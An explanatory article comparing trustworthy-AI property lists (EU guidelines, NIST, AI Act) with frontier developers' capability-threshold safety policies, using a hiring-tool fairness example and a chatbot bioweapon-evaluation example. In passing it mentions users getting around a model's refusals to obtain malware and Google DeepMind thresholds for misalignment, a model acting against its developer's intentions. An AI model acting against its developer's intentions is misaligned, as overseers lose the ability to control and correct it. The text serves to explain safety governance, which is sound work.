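# Capability-threshold safety policies and trustworthy AI frameworks compared

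## Two ways of writing rules for AI

Trustworthy AI frameworks and frontier safety policies are two kinds of rules for artificial intelligence (AI). A trustworthy AI framework, or property list, names desirable properties of AI systems, such as accuracy, fairness and transparency, and calls for developers or users to secure each one. Governments and international bodies write most of these lists. In a frontier safety policy, or threshold policy, a developer ties safeguards to dangerous levels of ability in its own models. Such a policy consists largely of if-then commitments, or promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going further".

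Property lists date from 2019 and threshold policies from September 2023. Neither has replaced the other. A company that sells a hiring product in Europe and trains its own large model now has to think about both. One team checks whether the product treats applicants fairly, and another tests whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

### Models, systems and the frontier

An AI model is the trained core of a product, and an AI system is the whole product, but people use the two words loosely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either. For AI that runs on neural networks, the paper proposes that a model consists of its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its trained parameters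 (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). A system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By that definition, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5, which powered it in early 2023, is a model.

The line between a model and the application built on it affects who has to fix what. In China's AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It held them at fault rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn out the obscene output. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

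A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and fit into many different products. This is close to the definition in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act also defines an AI system, but not an AI model as such. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "today's" means that the class changes over time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 would not be there now. A rule confined to frontier models covers only a small number of models at any moment.

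A property, in these lists, is a quality that a system has to some degree in use, such as how often its answers are right, whether it errs more for one group of people than for another, or whether anyone can find out why it produced a result. Most properties make sense only relative to the system's intended purpose, which is the use for which its provider supplies it. The AI Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A capability is something a model can do if someone tries hard enough to get it to, regardless of what its developer built it for. A propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary operation. For example, a model may be able to write working malware but almost never do so because its developer trained it to refuse, and a user who gets around the refusals still gets the malware.

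Harm is damage to people, organisations, society or the environment, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The AI Act and *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define risk in nearly the same way. In principle, this definition puts frequent small harms and rare enormous ones on a single scale, but the probability of the rare ones is very hard to estimate well, so rule-makers tend to focus on one kind or the other. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, focused its first policy on rare, enormous harms, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other work.

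### A hiring tool and a chatbot

The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives an example of software that ranks job applicants. The tool compares applicants' CVs, skills and past placements with job descriptions or earlier hiring records, and produces scores or a list such as the top five candidates. Recruiters can override the ranking, but they rely on it heavily. If past recruiters favoured men, a tool that learns from their decisions may keep ranking women low. The Commission mentions low rankings by gender and for people with disabilities as possible results, and it classes the tool as high-risk.

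A reviewer working from a list of properties would ask whether the ranking is accurate and fair, whether applicants know that software ranked them, whether rejected applicants can challenge the result, and who is responsible for mistakes. These questions depend on the software's intended purpose. Software that helps candidates tailor their CVs or only schedules interviews falls outside the Commission's high-risk class, although the same language model could power all three products.

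A reviewer applying a threshold policy would ask only whether the model inside the hiring tool could help cause a catastrophe. A model that can only sort CVs could not, so the review would end there. Anthropic's 2023 scheme would place such a model at the lowest level, along with programs that only play chess, where no safeguards apply. Discrimination would not bring the tool near a threshold, even if it ranked every woman below every man.

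Suppose a developer has trained a new chatbot model that someone with an undergraduate science degree might use to make a pathogen. Under a threshold policy, the developer's staff try to establish how much the model would help such a person, compared with what that person could do without it. OpenAI's baseline for this comparison is the tools available in 2021, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). If the help is large enough, the developer must have safeguards ready, such as filters that detect misuse and security that stops thieves from copying the weights.

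This case has already occurred. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without having shown that the models could give such help.

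A property list has some bearing on the chatbot too. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles from an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, says that systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use or foreseeable misuse. A model that teaches people to make pathogens plainly fails this test. But the principle doesn't specify a level of ability at which a developer must act, and other properties on the list can increase the danger. Accuracy is desirable in a hiring tool, but it makes a chatbot's advice on pathogens more dangerous. Anthropic gave the example of a system that fell below the 2023 threshold because its information about biological weapons was too unreliable to be useful.

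Both cases can also arise in one product. An employer's ranking tool may run on the same model that a developer has tested for its ability to help with pathogens. The developer's threshold policy applies to the model, while the fairness duties fall on the firm that built the model into a hiring product. EU legislators call such a firm a downstream provider.

### Property lists from 2019 to the AI Act

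The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines set seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. In July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, the group added a voluntary self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI.

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the guidelines appeared, ministers at the OECD adopted their own five principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. G20 leaders welcomed a version of them that June. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, and in 2024 added language on intentional misuse and on safely shutting down systems that behave in undesired ways. Forty-seven jurisdictions had endorsed the principles by the time the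 OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, its account of the 2024 update. The OECD's influence also extends beyond formal endorsement. Sun and colleagues trace most regulatory and standards definitions back to OECD texts, and the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system repeats the OECD's almost word for word.

In the United States, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, summarises the familiar properties (valid, safe, transparent, fair and so on) and a working method with four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will bear. Like a threshold policy, the framework states that development and deployment should cease safely where catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage those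 risks, but it gives no test for deciding when that point has come. NIST is now revising the framework.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 put the language of trustworthiness into binding law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page states that the Act aims to foster trustworthy AI and sorts systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices outright and places heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring. Those duties have yet to start. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* records that an amendment moved the date for hiring tools and other listed uses to 2 December 2027. The Act also sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice grew out of those duties.

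### Threshold policies from one company to twelve

Threshold policies began outside government. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year and credited the group. The company modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards.

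The British government took up the approach within weeks. It had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and on 27 October, five days before the summit opened, it published its own overview of what such policies might contain. The first of the nine processes it listed was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company specifies thresholds in advance, sets safeguards for each threshold, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are missing. The government said it was not mandating any of this. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

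At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations voluntarily agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and could define these by capability, estimated risk or other factors. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories made these promises "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI", so the threshold policies adopted the vocabulary of the property lists even where they did not adopt the method.

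Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list, six of the other eight signatories had published no safety framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

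METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere and NVIDIA also list unlawful discrimination among the harms they consider, a concern that also appears in the property lists. The contrast between the two kinds of rule is therefore sharpest for the nine policies with thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of all twelve, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

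Voluntary policies have since gained some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, including the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The companies still write their own frameworks and revise them often. METR's count in December 2025 covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its *Published company policies* index now lists version 3.4.

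### Five parts of a rule

Anyone who writes either kind of rule has to decide what it covers, what counts as evidence, who checks that evidence, what follows from the result, and how the rule changes over time. The outline below compares these decisions in the two traditions.

| Part | Trustworthy AI framework (property list) | Frontier safety policy (threshold policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI systems of all kinds, in their context of use; under the AI Act, the heaviest duties fall on listed uses such as hiring | A developer's most capable models, and a few routes to severe harm such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
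| Evidence | Signs that a system has each property in its intended use, such as error rates for different groups | Tests of the most a model can do, and of whether the safeguards hold |
| Checker | Often the developer or user, with a checklist; under the AI Act, a formal conformity assessment, in some cases by an outside body | Mainly the developer's own staff, with some outside testing and oversight |
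| Consequence | Correction of the fault; under the AI Act, legal duties and some outright bans | Stronger safeguards; if they are not ready, a delay or a halt |
| Revision | The issuing body or the legislature amends the text, usually after years | The company amends its own policy, sometimes several times a year |

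## How a list of properties becomes a requirement

Someone has to decide what fairness means for a piece of software before anyone can test for it. Property lists leave much of this work to a series of later decisions. An ethical principle (people deserve equal treatment) becomes a property of a system (its rankings do not discriminate). The property becomes a requirement that a particular firm look for bias and correct it. The firm then needs a metric (a number that stands in for the property) and documentation of the results. Finally, the firm itself or an outside body checks that the product meets the legal requirements, a step called conformity assessment.

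### Seven requirements, seven characteristics, seven articles

The EU's expert group derived its seven requirements from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, lists all seven. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the group's 52 experts.

The group's self-assessment checklist consists of questions under each requirement. Under fairness, for example, developers say whether they have a procedure for avoiding unfair bias and whether they considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one. A developer could truthfully answer yes to both and still sell a tool that ranks women low.

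*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) also lists seven items, which it calls characteristics. The AI Act sets out its requirements for high-risk systems in seven articles, 9 to 15. The three sets overlap a good deal, but the rows below match only roughly.

| EU expert group | NIST | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate item | Article 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Articles 9 and 15 |
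| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Article 10, on data governance |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Article 13 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Parts of Articles 9 and 10 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | None |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Articles 11 and 12 |

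NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy. Its framework divides the work of securing these characteristics into four functions. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and it applies at every stage. For a particular system, staff then map its context (who uses it and whom it could hurt), measure its risks, and manage them by deciding what to fix first. Following these steps shows an organisation when it has to choose a metric, but the organisation must decide which one to use.

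The AI Act's set is the only one of the three that is law. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the articles as legislators amended them in July 2026. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that supplies the system under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and test the system before putting it on sale.

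Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work) instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires that people be able to override and stop the system, and that its design help them stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

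Fairness has no article of its own. Article 9 covers it through fundamental rights and Article 10 through bias checks, so the provider's most concrete fairness duty is to examine its data. None of the seven articles sets a maximum gap between different groups' results.

### The hiring tool in numbers

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a ranking tool shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The women's selection rate is about 67% of the men's. Since 1978, US enforcement agencies have had a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intended it. With 30 men shortlisted, the tool would have needed to shortlist at least 24 women to meet the guideline.

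The ratio measures one form of fairness, equality of selection rates between groups, and doesn't account for who could do the job. A ratio of 0.67 could come from a tool that undervalues women's CVs, or from an accurate tool and a pool in which more of the men had the right training. It could also come from chance. With only 100 applicants in each group, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if the tool treated men and women identically. A good ratio doesn't show that a tool works well, because a tool that picked names at random would usually score close to 1 in a large pool and be useless to the employer. NIST adds that a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

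Under US law, a low ratio opens an inquiry, which the employer can answer by showing that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

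The guideline may not last. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The EEOC said other agencies could continue to apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act's provisions on adverse impact.

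To calculate the same ratio, a provider in Europe has to know which group each applicant belongs to. This is usually easy for sex and much harder for ethnicity or disability, because EU law restricts the use of such data. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, widened an existing exception. Providers and deployers may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

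### Why properties conflict

Suppose the employer could find out which of the 200 applicants would have done the job well, though in reality it never learns this about the people it rejects. Say that 30 of the men and 20 of the women were suited to the job, and that the tool produced the following results.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suited to the job | 30 | 20 |
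| Shortlisted | 30 | 20 |
| Shortlisted and suited | 24 | 16 |
| Suited people as a share of the shortlist | 80% | 80% |
| Suited applicants whom the tool missed | 20% | 20% |
| Unsuited applicants whom the tool shortlisted | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Four in five of the people shortlisted are suited, among both men and women. The tool also misses suited men and suited women at the same rate. But an unsuited man is 1.7 times as likely as an unsuited woman to be shortlisted, and the selection ratio is still 0.67. The provider can call this tool fair or unfair depending on which row it reports.

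Better tuning would not bring all the rows into line. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on scores that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is suited. Let PPV be the share of the shortlisted who are suited, FNR the share of suited people whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of unsuited people whom it lets through. By simple counting,

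FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the men, this gives an FPR of 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 8.6%, and for the women, 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 5%. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ unless the tool shortlists no unsuited people or misses every suited one.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if it matches the share of people who are suited in every group, so that 70% of women with a score of 0.7 are suited, as are 70% of men with that score. One might also want errors to fall equally on both groups, which in their version means that suited men and suited women get the same average score, y, and unsuited men and unsuited women get the same average score, x.

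Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of suited people in it. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For the men, x is then 0.43 × (1 − y), and for the women 0.25 × (1 − y). If x and y are the same for both groups, both equations hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, so the tool never makes a mistake. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, the provider has to give up either calibration or equal errors.

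The employer could meet the four-fifths guideline by adding the four next-ranked women to the shortlist, but this also has a drawback. If only one of them proved suited, the share of suited people among the shortlisted women would fall from 80% to 71%.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on whether one trusts the base rates. If "suited" means "later got good ratings from managers", and the managers underrate women, then the figures of 30 and 20 reflect the managers' prejudice as well as the applicants' ability. A tool could predict those ratings very accurately and reproduce the prejudice. Someone who suspects this has good reason to prefer equal selection rates, while someone who trusts the ratings will care more about accuracy within each group, and the theorems are compatible with both positions.

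Other pairs of properties can also conflict, though these conflicts are easier to avoid. NIST mentions conflicts between interpretability and privacy, and between predictive accuracy and interpretability. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. NIST writes that an analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot determine how an organisation should handle it. That depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make the decision transparently and be able to justify it. Article 9 of the AI Act likewise calls for providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike "an appropriate balance". Two providers could therefore strike different balances for the same tool, document their reasons, and both reasonably claim to have complied.

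### No pass mark

The property lists give little guidance on how much of a property is enough. NIST leaves both the metrics and their exact threshold values to human judgment. The official text of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 9* page goes further by requiring testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider must choose the standard before seeing the results.

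But the provider still chooses the threshold. The tool, with a selection ratio of 0.67, would pass if the provider had set a minimum of 0.6 and fail if it had set 0.8. Thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose, and an authority could object that 0.6 does not, but the Act contains no figure to support that objection. Article 9 also requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be "judged to be acceptable", but it contains no test of acceptability.

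The EU AI Act also makes accuracy a requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of the three terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also found legal shortcomings in Article 15 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

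Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. An error rate that is tolerable in CV-sorting software could be disastrous in a surgical robot, yet the same seven articles apply to both. To set pass marks, a legislature would have to write separate ones for each use.

The Act deals with this variety by tying most of its duties to the system's intended purpose, which the provider decides. Data must be representative for that purpose, thresholds must suit it, and tests must show that the system performs consistently for it. If a provider supplies the ranking tool for warehouse jobs in Spain, it needs data and tests for those jobs. A hospital in Finland that used the tool to rank nurses would be relying on a ranking that nobody had tested for nurses. Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this covers only unintended uses that someone could have predicted. The method works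 best for finished, single-purpose products. A general-purpose model, such as the one inside the hiring tool, has no single purpose to measure it against.

### Late standards and postponed duties

EU legislators expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but they then have to justify their approach themselves.

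The European Parliament's research service records in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline that August. By October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place and the rest were still in development.

That one, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a fundamental step towards compliance. But as the Estonian standards body EVS points out, it mainly serves Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. A firm could follow EN 18286 closely and still not know what selection ratio or accuracy its hiring tool needs.

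The drafts closer to Articles 9 to 15 are still some way from publication. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee has 35 publications in development and 18 already out, including a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that bears on Article 9, went out to national members for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027, and its *prEN 18229-1* page lists the logging standard for 30 May 2027.

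The standards bodies have tried to work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft approved at the comment stage skips the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time but means publishing standards with known objections unresolved. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on 27 November 2026. Openness matters because a committee that decides how to measure bias also decides part of what the law means by it.

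Legislators responded to the delay by moving the deadlines. For hiring tools and the Act's other listed uses, the July amendment postponed Articles 9 to 15 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. In the amendment's preamble, legislators attributed the change to late standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. If the logging standard appears on schedule, providers of hiring tools will have about six months to adopt it before the deadline.

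Many tools will not have to comply even after the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly after that. A provider that starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the Act sets no deadline for a private employer's unchanged hiring tool.

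## How a capability threshold becomes a requirement

People who write threshold policies start with a possible disaster and work backwards to something they can test. For a chatbot that might help a science graduate make a pathogen, the developer first writes a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm and by which steps, and then looks for the step that stops most people today. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the unwritten kind, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. A model that supplied this help would remove an obstacle, so the developer makes that ability a capability threshold, the level at which it must strengthen its safeguards.

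Once the threshold is set, staff test the model, compare the results with the threshold, choose safeguards and check that they hold. Somebody then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or pause work on it. METR's list of elements common to the published policies is similar: thresholds, tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities, protection of the weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and arrangements for accountability and revision.

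Cohere and NVIDIA take a different approach and look at how someone will use a model, much as the property lists do. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, considers how likely and how serious a harm would be in a customer's setting. NVIDIA considers a model's capabilities together with its use and degree of autonomy.

### Why companies test for capability

A company could instead set a limit on risk itself, such as a one-in-1,000 chance per year that its model leads to a man-made epidemic. Suppose that 50 people a year try to start one, and that a new model raises each person's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The yearly risk rises from about one in 2,000 to one in 200, which is over the limit. If only five people try, the risk with the model is about one in 2,000, which is under the limit. Nobody knows whether the true number is nearer five or 50, because there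 are too few past cases. But the company can test whether the model gives useful help, and a capability threshold is based on that help, not on the number of attackers.

A compute threshold is easier still to apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a figure that a developer can estimate before training starts. But two models trained with the same amount of computing may have very different capabilities, and better training methods let newer models below the threshold match older ones above it. Compute is therefore most useful as an easy way to decide which models to test.

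An outcome threshold is a level of damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the level for severe harm at about the same point as Anthropic's first policy, but counts grave injuries as well as deaths. The definition helps staff decide which threat models matter, and it is part of the company's criteria for choosing what to track. Staff can't use it to determine whether a particular model is dangerous, because no test can safely produce the outcome.

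Safety policies can use capability as a proxy for risk because some harms are impossible without it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its thresholds on the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path. It treats the risks from a model below all its thresholds as acceptable. This reasoning is sound if the threat model is right, but if the threat model has missed a path, a model below every threshold could still be dangerous. A model that has the capabilities may also cause no harm, because it refuses, few people have access to it, or nobody tries to use it that way.

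### The thresholds in 2026

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In the table, "hardened" means protected by strong security measures.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
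| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

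Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that a model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. The research levels concern models that could speed up AI development to a potentially destabilising degree. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons and for research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

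Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, which is close to OpenAI's High level, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, from whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

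Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is that the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that AI progress runs at double both its expected rate and its fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If computing and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a fivefold acceleration, so the same speed-up could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

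OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares the help a model gives with new weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a company compared each model with the previous one instead, each release might add too little to reach the threshold, even if the latest model gave a lot of help in total.

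### From test scores to a level

No single test can show directly that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. OpenAI therefore sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. To assess Astra's laboratory skills, the company used four tests and took most of the thresholds from human experts' scores.

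| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about biology. On the third test, Astra's raw score was below the threshold, and it passed only when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This estimate is deliberately high, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, with the best available tools. OpenAI still treats any single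 set of results as a lower bound on what other people could get the model to do.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change this conclusion, and that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. Four other tests covered the harder design work behind the Critical level, and Astra fell short on all of them. On one, which involved predicting how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI chose 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said such thresholds are difficult to set.

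A score starts a discussion but does not decide the level by itself. OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. Google DeepMind adds a safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If the analysis shows that the model is still far from the level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

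### Choosing safeguards and deciding what to do

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI staff list the ways that capability could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and choose how to measure whether those safeguards work. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose narrower access or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

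Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. It requires an "acceptable level" of risk, taking into account the expected effect of the safeguards, the scope of the release and what similar public models already offer. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The AI Act similarly requires a provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable without defining how much is acceptable. Threshold policies are more specific about when a developer must act, but they also don't specify how much protection is enough.

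The companies also differ in when the duty begins. At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before external release. At Critical, it must have them during development too, and halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, but its security conditions for the weights also apply to further development.

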